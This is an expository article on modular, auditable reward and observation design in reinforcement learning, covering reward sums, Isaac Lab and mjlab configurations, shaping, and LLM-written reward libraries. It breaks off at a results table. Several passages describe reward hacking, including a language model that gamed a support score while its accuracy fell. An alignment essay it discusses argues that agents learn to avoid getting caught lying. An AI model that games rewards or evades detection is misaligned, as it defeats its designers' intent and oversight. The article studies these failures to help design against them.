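# Modular and auditable reward and observation design in reinforcement learning

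## What it means to separate and inspect the parts of a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Whatever the agent acts on, such as a simulated robot, a video game or a conversation with a user, is its environment. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a cycle in which, at every time step, the agent observes its state, acts, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state.

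Before training starts, designers decide what the agent can observe and what earns reward. Both usually have several parts. A reward for driving has to cover collisions, speed and comfort, and a robot's observation may include dozens of sensor readings. Modular design means writing the reward and the observation as named parts that a person can edit one at a time. Auditable design means someone outside the training process can check what training rewarded, what the agent could observe and what it learned.

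### Basic vocabulary

The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment. The observation is the information the agent receives about the state, which may be partial or noisy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a maze in which the agent may see only what is in front of it. The same image of a door could come from many places, each requiring a different action. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, usually a neural network. When one observation leaves out too much, designers often give the policy the last few observations together.

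The reward is a single number for each step. Agents do not maximise it step by step, however. They maximise the return, which adds up future rewards and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point on each of two steps and gains 10 on the third, when it arrives. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. With γ = 0.5, it is −1 − 0.5 + 0.25 × 10 = 1. With γ = 0, only the first step counts, so the return is −1 and the robot has no reason to set out. The discount factor also favours speed. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 in 17.

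The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. It is an expectation because the environment, and often the policy, involves chance.

### How reward becomes a policy

Value-based methods learn the Q-function and then choose the action with the highest value. After each step, the algorithm moves its old estimate part of the way toward a target, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the old estimate was 5, the reward was −1 and the best next action is worth 8, then with γ = 0.9 the target is −1 + 7.2 = 6.2. The gap of 1.2 is the temporal-difference error, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 5.12. Reward affects the policy only by changing these estimates.

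Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. The algorithm runs the policy, records the returns, and makes actions that preceded high returns more probable. Because it doesn't have to search for the action with the highest value, it suits continuous actions such as motor torques. As Murphy explains, these methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, whereas value-based learning with a neural network may diverge. But the gradient estimates are noisy, so learning can be slow. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return and learn from the difference, called the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than expected.

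Actor-critic methods train both a policy and a value function. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes how the actor selects actions, the critic estimates their value, and the critic's temporal-difference error is used to update the actor. The reward therefore influences the policy through the critic, whose errors affect what the actor learns.

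The same terms apply to language models. The policy is the model, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show that when the only reward comes at the end of an answer and γ = 1, the return at every token equals that reward.

### Rewards as sums, observations as lists

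Designers usually build the single reward number out of several separately written signals:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is a reward term (also called a component, module or criterion) and each w is its weight. The aggregation is the rule that combines the terms, in this case a weighted sum. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of methods in which language models write and revise reward code, reports that most of the Python functions they produce have this form, and that later revisions mainly tune the weights. In one of its examples, the reward for a robot that must pick up a cube is R = reach + lift + hold, with every weight equal to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that weighted sums are also typical in driving.

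The weights in a reward function are harder to justify than the terms. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) penalises collisions, deviation from a desired speed, and unnecessary lane changes and accelerations. Its five weights, found by trial and error, are 1, 0.5, 20, 0.01 and 0.01. A reader cannot tell from those numbers alone which goal counts most, because the effect of a weight depends on the units and typical size of its term. If a distance were measured in millimetres instead of metres, its weight would have to be a thousand times smaller to leave the reward unchanged. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that there is no intuitive guideline for balancing the terms.

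An observation can be a list in the same way. For a robot that carries a cup of coffee it might read:

o = (joint angles, joint velocities, tilt of the cup, distance to the door)

Each entry is an observation channel. A designer can add or delete one without rewriting the others, but deleting a channel does not always remove the information in it. For example, a policy that receives the last few observations together can compute joint velocities from successive joint angles, even without a velocity channel.

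### Separate in specification, separate in effect

A part is separate in specification if a person can write, read and edit it without editing the others. It is separate in effect if changing it alters only the behaviour it is meant to govern. A weighted sum of reward terms makes the terms separate in specification with almost no extra work, but does not guarantee that they are separate in effect.

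Take the coffee robot and give it two reward terms. The speed term governs how fast it travels, and the spill term subtracts points for spilled coffee. Suppose it has three paces to choose from:

| Pace | Speed term | Spill term | Total, weights 1 and 1 | Total, weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 | **4** | 8 |
| Medium | 6 | −3 | 3 | **9** |
| Fast | 7 | −8 | −1 | 6 |

With both weights at 1, the best policy is to go slowly, and nothing spills. A designer who finds the robot too slow doubles the speed weight. The best policy is now the medium pace, and the robot spills coffee on every trip. Changing the speed weight has changed how much the robot spills, even though the spill term's code and weight are the same.

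The choice depends only on the ratio between the weights. Halving the spill weight would have given totals of 4, 4.5 and 3, the same ranking as doubling the speed weight. The two changes look like different decisions in a log of code changes ("penalise spills less" and "reward speed more"), but an agent that maximises the sum makes the same choice after either one.

Reward terms can be separate in effect, but the condition is strong. Suppose one term depends only on a robot's pace, another depends only on the colour of its indicator light, and neither choice affects the other's later rewards. The best pace and the best colour then stay the same when either weight changes, as long as both weights remain positive. Physical tasks seldom divide this cleanly, because every term depends on the same body, battery and time. Even when the task does, a neural network that computes both choices from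 shared parameters may not keep them separate. Q-functions add up term by term for a fixed policy, but this doesn't make the terms separate, because changing a weight generally changes the policy.

### Reward hacking

In the coffee example, the designer at least gets the behavior the formula describes, a different compromise between speed and spills. A robot could do worse by pouring the coffee away before the spill sensor switches on, then running at full speed without losing points. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

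*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a language model trained to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms. One measured the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, another measured how far the retrieved passages supported the answer, and the rest penalised tool use, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. Every term counted toward the reward whether or not the answer was right. Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. By then the support score was about 88%.

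Verma concludes that the structure of the sum causes the problem, and that re-tuning the weights only moves the hack elsewhere. That seems right for moderate weights. A very large weight on correctness would reduce the incentive to hack, but the other four terms would then have little effect.

Theoretical results suggest there is little hope of writing a list of reward terms that no policy can exploit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls the written reward a proxy for the true one, and calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. It proves that, across all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. Leaving terms out of the proxy usually does not help either. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding standard. It starts from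 a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. A policy counts as hacking if it optimises the proxy but gets less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, a reward term can measure ordinary behaviour well but fail once an algorithm optimises it hard.

### What an audit can examine

An audit of a reinforcement learning agent has three possible objects: the reward code, the observations supplied to the agent, and the learned policy.

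Reward code is text that a reviewer can read, whether a person or a language model wrote it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) set out eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on driving. Some checks need little more than the code and a clear idea of the task, such as whether the reward function omits an outcome that matters, counts the same outcome twice, or rewards a way of driving when it should measure results. The researchers judged that 13 of the 19 publications made the last mistake. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Another check is whether the reward function ranks two trips as people would. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures something similar by comparing a stakeholder's preferences over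 behaviour with those the reward function implies, and warns that the result is only as reliable as the preferences people state.

Researchers do not always release their code with a paper. For ten of the papers, Knox and colleagues tried to describe the reward function in full, which typically required detailed correspondence with the researchers who wrote it. Their last check treats it as a warning sign when a paper omits the reward function, discount factor, time-step length or termination rule.

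An auditor can also list the agent's observation channels and compare them with the reward terms. If the coffee robot loses points for spills but has no channel for the tilt of the cup, it may be unable to learn what causes the penalty. If a channel carries something irrelevant to the task, the policy may come to depend on it. The list alone does not show which of the available channels the agent uses.

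The learned policy, by contrast, consists of many numerical parameters produced by optimisation, with no names or comments, so an auditor has to test its behaviour or build a readable approximation of it. Watching it act is not always enough, because some faults, such as excessive contact force, are hard to see on video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated robot that scored well on the benchmark's own reward for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. In the same study, human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 for table-top manipulation but only 0.36 for assistive care.

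### Why people want separable parts

The most obvious reason to separate reward terms is reuse. A term that rewards a gripper for approaching an object can be used in both cube-lifting and button-pressing tasks. Separate terms also help with debugging. Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward code, records how each term changes during training and gives that record to the model before the next revision. A designer working by hand can use the same kind of record to find a term that stays at zero, or one so large that the others have little effect.

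Accountability requires a record that outsiders can follow. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a standard document that states a system's owner, its goal, the dates its reward function is in use, and the reasons for choosing reinforcement learning over a fixed or hand-designed policy. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) argues that regulators as well as designers need to know what a system optimises. Such a document is easier to write and check when the reward function's terms are named.

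Separate terms can also expose reward hacking earlier, because a total hides which of its parts is growing, but they need to be used alongside a separate evaluation. In Verma's run, the total looked healthy, and a separate accuracy test was needed to reveal the decline. When reward rises while evaluation results fall, Verma advises checking the individual terms first, since they should show where the extra reward comes from. However, the 2025 driving survey warns that superfluous terms make tuning harder, send conflicting signals and obscure the main objective.

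Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, also care about what reward functions contain. The essay *Reward Function Design* argues that almost every reward function in the literature depends only on outwardly visible behaviour, and that this is dangerous in a very capable agent. In practice, a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught lying, and the essay predicts that training will teach the agent to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying. The argument is about future systems and no experiment supports it, but adjusting weights would not fix the flaw it describes.

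The essay also distinguishes reward hacking from goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the agent's learned values diverge from it in unfamiliar situations. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans by those learned values, and the reward arrives only after it acts. For example, many people refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, even though the brain's reward system would score the drug highly. Someone who read only the reward function would wrongly predict that they would take it.

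## Robot training environments built from named reward and observation terms

Robots that learn by reinforcement learning usually train in simulation, where thousands of copies can practise at once and falls cause no damage. In Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's training framework, designers can write the reward and the observation as lists of named terms. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a lighter framework that adopts this design but runs on a different physics engine.

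### A task declared as configuration

*Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a framework in which an environment is made of managers, software components that each handle one job: observations, actions, rewards, terminations (the conditions that end an episode), commands (such as a target speed), curricula (schedules that adjust the difficulty), events (such as random pushes) and recording. The designer fills in a configuration instead of writing the simulation loop, and the managers call its entries at the right moment of every step.

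A reward term has three fields, which appear in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.managers.manager_term_cfg* as func, params and weight. The function computes the term's value for each simulated robot, the parameters are its settings, and the weight multiplies the result. If the weight is zero, the manager ignores the term. The reward for one step is

r = Δt · (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ)

where each f is the output of one function and Δt is the length of a control step in seconds. mjlab includes Δt by default, so that a robot controlled 100 times a second does not collect twice as much reward as one controlled 50 times a second.

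An observation term also has a function and parameters, but no weight. It has its own settings for noise, clipping (cutting off extreme values), scaling and the number of past readings to keep, and mjlab adds a delay setting to imitate slow sensors. The order of these operations affects how much noise the policy receives. For example, if a joint-velocity channel has noise of up to 1.5 radians per second and a scale of 0.05, adding the noise before scaling reduces it to at most 0.075, while adding it afterwards makes it 20 times larger. The mjlab reference documentation puts noise before clipping and scaling, but Zakka and colleagues list it after them, so a reviewer who had only the paper could badly misjudge the size of the noise.

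### The terms of a walking task

The H1 is a humanoid robot made by the company Unitree. In its Isaac Lab walking task, the robot receives a target speed and turning rate and has to match them. A copy of the reward configuration in Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* includes these terms:

| Name in the configuration | What the function measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| track_lin_vel_xy_exp | Match to the target forward and sideways speed | 1.0 |
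| track_ang_vel_z_exp | Match to the target turning rate | 1.0 |
| feet_air_time | Time a foot spends off the ground in a step | 0.25 |
| termination_penalty | Whether the episode ended in failure, such as a fall | −200 |
| lin_vel_z_l2 | Squared vertical speed of the body | Switched off |

The speed term equals exp(−e²/σ²), where e is the error in metres per second and σ is a parameter set to 0.5. The term is 1 when the error is zero, 0.78 when it is 0.25, and 0.02 when it is 1. A larger σ would raise the value for any nonzero error, so a designer can shift the balance between terms without changing their weights.

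Because each weight is multiplied by the time step Δt, the penalty of −200 is smaller than it looks beside weights of 1. At 50 control steps a second, Δt is 0.02 and a fall subtracts 4 points, as much as the robot earns from four seconds of perfect speed tracking. (The robot also loses whatever it would have earned in the rest of the episode.) At 100 steps a second, a fall would subtract only 2 points, while perfect tracking would still earn 1 point per second. Multiplying by Δt keeps totals steady only for terms that accrue continuously, so a designer who changes the control rate also changes the relative size of a one-off penalty without editing it.

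The last row of the table shows how designers reuse terms. The H1 configuration inherits the terms of a general walking task, including a penalty on vertical motion that Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* defines as the square of the body's vertical velocity. The configuration removes this penalty by setting the term to None, perhaps because a humanoid's body has to bob as it walks.

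However, Zakka and colleagues warn that when one Isaac Lab configuration inherits from another, a misspelled field name creates a new field and leaves the inherited one in place, with no error at any stage. For example, a designer who tried to turn off the "lin_vel_z_l2" penalty but typed the digit 1 for the letter l would unknowingly train with the penalty on. In mjlab, designers copy an existing configuration and edit the copy, which avoids this problem and makes two versions easier to compare line by line.

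Such comparisons show where designers disagree. For the G1, a smaller Unitree humanoid, the third-party *Parameter Tuning Guide* lists weights of 0.5 for turning, 0.15 for staying alive and 0.5 for alternating left and right steps with a period of 0.8 seconds. The stepping term prescribes how to walk, much as the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues criticised prescribed how to drive instead of rewarding the results. The stepping term may not be necessary. Zakka and colleagues describe a reward for the same robot that combines speed tracking with penalties for excessive body rotation, angular momentum, joint-limit violations, abrupt changes of action and foot slip, and they report that a natural running gait emerged in simulation and on the real robot.

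According to mjlab's *Environment Configuration*, the names in a configuration are arbitrary and serve to identify terms in the training logs. A term called "safety" could compute anything, so an auditor has to read the function behind it. The auditor also needs the curriculum settings, because a curriculum can change a reward weight from its configured starting value during training.

### One script or many managers

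Isaac Lab also has a direct workflow, in which a single class contains the whole environment. NVIDIA's *Manager Configuration*, a page from a training course, describes it as easy to learn, open to code optimisation and suitable for complex logic that is hard to split. Its drawbacks are that a long script is prone to errors and usually serves only one scenario. The manager-based workflow takes longer to set up, but teams can divide the work and reuse the parts. NVIDIA expects fewer errors in how the parts interact and recommends this workflow to new users.

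Managers make environments run somewhat slower. *Isaac Lab* describes the overhead as modest and attributes most of it to CPU coordination and launching GPU operations, not to the physics. Zakka and colleagues consider the slowdown worthwhile. Their earlier framework, MuJoCo Playground, had no managers, and they found its environments harder to maintain and extend.

Managers specify the H1's reward terms separately in code, but the policy still trains on their sum, so the terms can interfere with each other, as the speed and spill terms did for the coffee robot.

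The managers also log each term's contribution to an episode's reward, but penalties are easy to misread in these logs. Once the H1 has learned never to fall, its termination penalty is logged as zero, as it would be for a term that does nothing, yet removing it might bring the falls back. A designer has to train again without a term to find out how it affects the policy. mjlab also has a metrics manager for quantities such as success rates, which have no weight and do not enter the reward. Designers can use it for the kind of separate evaluation that revealed the decline in Verma's run.

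### What the critic sees and the policy does not

Both frameworks let designers sort observation terms into groups, each with its own processing. A common choice is one group for the policy and another for the critic, the network that estimates returns. The critic is used only during training, so it can receive privileged information that only a simulator has, such as the exact friction of the floor. The policy has to run on a real robot, where even the body's forward speed is hard to measure directly. Researchers call this arrangement asymmetric actor-critic.

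Suppose the robot steps onto a slippery patch and falls behind its target speed. A critic that receives friction as an input predicts a low return there, so the step's advantage is close to zero and training does not discourage it. Without that input, the critic would predict too high a return, and training would discourage the step even though the friction caused the slowdown. Giving this privileged observation only to the critic makes the advantage estimates less noisy, and the policy does not learn to depend on a measurement it will lack after deployment.

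An auditor can read the policy group as a complete list of the inputs the deployed robot can respond to. Terms that appear only in the critic group are quantities the designers thought the robot could not measure or did not need. If a penalty depends on one of these quantities, as the foot slip penalty depends on contact forces, the policy has to infer it from joint and motion sensor readings. Isaac Lab also has a noise switch for each group, so a reviewer can confirm that the policy trained on noisy readings even if the critic had clean ones.

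The split limits the policy's inputs, but privileged information still influences which actions training reinforces. The list of inputs also cannot rule out a shortcut, in which the policy relies on a permitted input that merely happens to predict the right action. Some projects train one policy on the full simulator state and then train a camera-based policy to imitate it, so the auditor has to read the observation lists of both.

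### Rewards inside multi-agent environments

Isaac Lab's interface for training several agents together is available only in the direct workflow. Developers of multi-agent tools have generally been slow to separate the reward from the environment. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) reviews five widely used tools: PettingZoo, OpenSpiel, RLlib, MARLlib and EPyMARL. In all five, the environment computes the rewards, and none has an independent reward module that researchers can reuse across environments. To support shared rewards, MARLlib keeps separate cooperative versions of its environments, each with rewritten reward code.

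In a multi-agent environment, the reward design also determines which agents receive each reward, and this affects how they behave. Suppose two agents gather resources and lose points for each step. If they share all rewards, their best plan is to divide the field between them. If each is rewarded only for what it collects, an agent may do better by first taking the resource nearest its partner, even though the pair then takes longer to finish.

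Published descriptions sometimes leave unclear which agents receive a reward or penalty. The 2017 paper that introduced MADDPG, a multi-agent actor-critic method, includes a task in which agents must spread out over landmarks without colliding. Maisonhaute and colleagues could not tell from the paper whether a collision penalized every agent or only those involved. In the released code, all the agents share the penalty.

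The MARLKIT framework separates the reward calculation from the environment's dynamics. The environment reports events, such as "agent 1 collected a resource", each with a default value, and a separate reward model converts these values into rewards. If one of two agents collects a resource worth 1, the default model gives that agent 1 and the other 0, the cooperative model gives each 0.5, and the zero-sum model gives them 1 and −1. In a resource-collecting experiment, total reward differed substantially across four reward models with everything else fixed. The separation is incomplete, because a generic reward model can redistribute the default values, but someone still has to decide how bad or good each event is relative to the others, such as a collision compared with a missed resource.

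### When a new term leaves the best policy unchanged

Managers make it easy to add a reward term, but a new term may change which behaviour is best. Sometimes the designer intends this, as with a penalty for jerky movement. Other terms are meant only to help the agent find behaviour that the reward already favours. Ideally, these terms would speed up learning without changing the best policy. In mjlab's cube-lifting task, for example, the reward first guides the gripper towards the cube and then encourages lifting it.

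In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced a type of term with this property, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

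The sum telescopes: every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of a task that never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. For any policy, the new Q-function is therefore

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Because Φ(s) is the same for every action, the ranking of actions in each state does not change, and neither does the best policy.

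A simple progress bonus has no such guarantee. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step that brings it closer to its goal and loses nothing for moving away. It walks in a loop, and its distance from the goal goes from 5 metres to 4, 3, 4 and back to 5. The table compares this bonus with a shaping term whose potential is minus the distance, using γ = 0.9.

| Distance before and after the step | Progress bonus | Shaping term |
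|---|---|---|
| 5 → 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 → 3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 3 → 4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 4 → 5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The bonus adds 2 points per lap as long as the robot keeps circling. The shaping rewards, once discounted, add up to 1.72 for the lap. The robot would collect the same amount by standing still for four steps, so it gains nothing by circling. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the problem with such bonuses in 1998, when a simulated bicycle that earned reward for heading towards its goal learned to ride in circles.

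Multiplying F by a constant is the same as multiplying Φ by that constant. A designer can therefore set the weight of a shaping term to any fixed value without changing the best policy, which is not true of most reward terms. This guarantee covers only the best policy, and a neural network trained for a limited time may learn a different one.

The guarantee is also easy to break by accident. The term needs the learner's γ, which is usually set in the training algorithm's settings, outside the reward configuration. If the term uses 1 while the learner uses 0.99, the robot receives an extra 0.01 × Φ(s′) at every step. When potentials are positive, this gives it a small reward for staying in high-potential states.

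### Few readable terms or informative ones

The most helpful potential is the best return the agent can obtain from each state. With that choice, the shaped reward is zero for the best action and negative for all others, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues point out in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) that this makes the reward function dense, with non-zero values in most states, and harder to interpret. The designer also has to solve the task before computing this potential.

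EXPRD places rewards only at the goal and at a limited number of other states, say five. Any policy that is best under the new reward must also be best under the original one. Within those limits, the method makes the reward as informative as possible. For each wrong action in each state, it calculates how much worse the action is than the right one when counting rewards only a few steps ahead. The reward scores lower wherever this gap is smaller than the true long-run gap. The algorithm adds states one at a time, choosing whichever improves the score most.

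Devidze and colleagues tested EXPRD on a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. For comparison, they handwrote a reward that gave +1 for the right action and −1 for the others in five important cells. This reward led the agent to a worse policy. They class this fault with the "reward bugs" that potential-based shaping was designed to prevent. EXPRD fixed the problem using the same five cells. When it chose the cells itself, three were enough for comparable performance.

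In another task, an agent on a line had to pick up a key before going to the goal. It could not learn from the original reward, which came only at the end, but it learned when EXPRD assigned rewards to five of the 40 states in a simplified map. One of the large rewards was for picking up the key, which a reader can easily recognise as a sensible subgoal.

EXPRD requires at least an approximately optimal policy before it can design a reward. This suits a teacher preparing exercises for a learner better than an engineer whose robot cannot yet walk. EXPRD also measures readability by how few states have a non-zero reward, which suits grid worlds better than robots. A penalty on motor torque is non-zero in almost every state, so it would be classed as dense, but it takes one line in a configuration and engineers easily understand it.

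### Tests for the goal, signals for the learner

EXPRD still produces a single reward function that has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) assigns these jobs to different functions. A pass-fail test takes a trajectory, the record of an episode, and returns 1 if it meets a requirement, such as a running robot keeping its torso high enough, and 0 otherwise. An indicative test returns a number for how well the robot did on one measure. The goal is to pass every pass-fail test, and the indicative tests only provide guidance.

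The agent still needs a reward to learn from, so the method builds one by comparing pairs of trajectories. Two that pass everything count as equal. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests is better. If the numbers are the same, the method compares results on the hardest test first, meaning the one with the lowest pass rate so far, and then on the others in turn. If the trajectories are still tied, it turns to the indicative tests, starting with the measure that training has improved least. A neural network takes the indicative results as input and learns to assign returns R₁ and R₂ that agree with these verdicts, using the formula

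P(trajectory 1 is better) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A further network divides each return into rewards for individual steps, and a standard algorithm trains the policy on those.

One experiment used Walker-Run, a benchmark task in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run fast with its torso upright and at least 1.2 metres high. The benchmark's own reward is

(3 × stand + upright)/4 × (5 × move + 1)/6

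The benchmark's reward gives standing height three times the weight of uprightness. Even so, the policy trained on it stayed upright but did not keep its torso high enough. The test-driven policy satisfied both requirements at about the same speed. Its tests used only the three quantities already in the benchmark's reward, so the improvement came from how the method combined them, not from extra information about the task.

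Yu and colleagues report that their method matched or outperformed the hand-written rewards across the benchmark tasks, with no weights to tune. Learning was slower at the start, and in Walker-Run the robot was less steady on all three measures. With a different learning algorithm, PPO, the method performed comparably on several tasks and much worse on others. They also prove that training moves the policy closer to passing every test, provided that a trajectory closer to a full pass never receives a lower return than one farther away. The comparison rules only approximate that condition, because the true distances are unknown during training.

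An auditor can interpret a height requirement of 1.2 metres much more easily than a weight of 3, because its meaning does not depend on the other terms. But the reward that trains the policy now comes from neural networks, so the auditor can no longer see how much of a step's reward was for height and how much was for speed. The tests can also miss something the designer cared about. For example, a robot that ran in an absurd way with its torso above 1.2 metres would still pass.

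## A reusable library of reward terms maintained by a language model

Writing a reward function by hand takes many attempts. Since 2023, several research groups have used language models for this trial and error. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model maintains a library of named reward terms and assembles each new reward function from it.

### EUREKA and the terms it loses

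The best-known earlier system, *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), gives GPT-4 a task description and the environment's source code and prompts it to write reward functions in Python. Eureka samples 16 functions per round, trains a policy on each, and scores the policies with a task metric, such as forward speed for a running robot. It then gives the model the round's best function, with the logged values of each reward term, and prompts it for 16 more. After five rounds, it returns the best function from any round. These functions outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

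GPT-4 often changed only one or two terms at a time, but it rewrote the whole program each time, so the other terms could change too. Each round also builds on the best function from the previous round, even if an earlier one was better. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *R²E* that after one bad round the model no longer works from the better function. A grasping term that worked in round two can disappear in round three, and the model then has to reinvent it.

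Later systems keep more of their history. Chang and colleagues store the five best reward functions. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges all the functions tried so far in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search to divide effort between branches that scored well and branches it has barely explored. *R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) had already swapped individual terms between stored functions. MLREF adds a separate, lasting record for each term.

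### One round of MLREF

The language model first writes a specification for each term, with its name, its purpose, and the names and types of its inputs. For a robot that opens a drawer, a term named "handle_distance_reward" might take the positions of the gripper and the handle as inputs, with the purpose of bringing the two together. In response to a second request, the model turns each specification into a Python function.

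The first library has four to six terms. MLREF makes three variants of it in parallel, builds a reward function from each and trains a policy on each. From the second round on, the model reads the training logs, writes an analysis of what helped and what hurt, and plans edits of four kinds:

- **Add** a term, starting from a new specification.
- **Delete** a term that is redundant or harmful.
- **Modify** a term's code but keep its specification.
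- **Rewrite** both the code and the specification.

Liu and colleagues instruct the model to keep a term's name when it rewrites the term, to make tracking easier. This could make tracking harder for an auditor, because the same name in the logs may refer to different versions of the term before and after a rewrite.

After training, MLREF merges the variants. It discards any that scored more than 0.1 below the best result so far and combines the terms of the rest. If two variants have a term with the same name, it keeps the version that performed better. For example, if the best score so far is 0.60, a round might go like this:

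| Variant | Score | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | reach (version 2), grasp |
| B | 0.55 | reach (version 3), lift |
| C | 0.30 | reach (version 4), push |

MLREF discards C, and the new library contains version 2 of reach, grasp and lift. If no variant had scored at least 0.50, MLREF would have rolled back to the previous library and told the model which edits had failed.

Terms that work separately may not work together. In this example, no policy has trained on both grasp and lift, although Liu and colleagues write that merging does not sacrifice quality. The value of a term can depend heavily on the others. *MAPL* (2026) trained a legged robot on terms for velocity, stability and smoothness. The velocity term alone produced almost no walking, while all three together earned nearly twice the return of the best pair. Merging can also undo a deletion, because a term that A deletes comes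 back if B keeps it.

### How MLREF sets the weights

Each reward function uses at most five terms from the library. To choose them and set their weights, MLREF gives every term two scores. For the first, the language model picks the terms it rates most useful and proposes weights, which MLREF rescales to add up to 1.

The second score is the correlation between the term's value and the task metric over the course of training. MLREF smooths both curves and, because a reward may take time to improve performance, compares the term's value with the metric up to 10 steps later, keeping the highest correlation. It then repeats the calculation on the changes in each curve over 30 steps and averages the two results. It includes the changes because any two curves that drift upwards during training will correlate, even if they are unrelated.

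MLREF averages both scores with those from earlier rounds, then converts the correlations c into shares that add up to 1:

share of term i = exp(cᵢ/0.25) / (exp(c₁/0.25) + exp(c₂/0.25) + …)

This exaggerates differences between correlations. In a library of two terms with correlations of 0.9 and 0.4, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. A term's weight w is the average of its correlation share and its share of the model's judgement.

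Choosing the five terms with the highest weights would give new terms little chance to prove themselves. MLREF therefore ranks terms by an upper-confidence-bound rule, which adds a bonus for terms it has rarely used:

w + 0.2 × √ln(U + 1) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of times MLREF has selected the term, and U is the sum of n over all terms in the library. With U = 20, a term that MLREF has never selected gets a bonus of 0.35, and one it has selected nine times gets 0.03. The unselected term would therefore rank higher even if its weight were 0.05 and the other's were 0.30. The bonus affects only the ranking, so the unselected term would still enter the reward function with a weight of 0.05.

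A term's correlation does not depend on its size. If the language model multiplied a term's output by 100, the term's correlation would stay the same, but it would contribute 100 times as much to the reward. Liu and colleagues leave this to the language model, which they instruct to rescale terms that are much larger than the others.

### Results on 17 tasks

Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with EUREKA and RF-Agent on seven tasks from Isaac Gym, an older NVIDIA simulator, and ten from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark for pairs of robot hands. Each system had about 80 training runs per task. The researchers then trained five new policies on the best reward function each system had found.

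They call the Isaac Gym tasks locomotion, although three of the seven involve a robot hand or arm. On these tasks, a normalised score of 0 means performance equal to training on the task metric alone, and 1 means performance equal to training with an expert's reward function. The middle row of the table uses the same baselines, which come from Gao and colleagues, but leaves out Franka Cabinet, in which a robot arm opens a drawer.

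| Average result | EUREKA | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, normalised score | 2.14 | 2.63 | **3.29** |
| Locomotion without Franka Cabinet | **1.64** | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| Manipulation, success rate | 0.664 | 0.651 | **0.708** |

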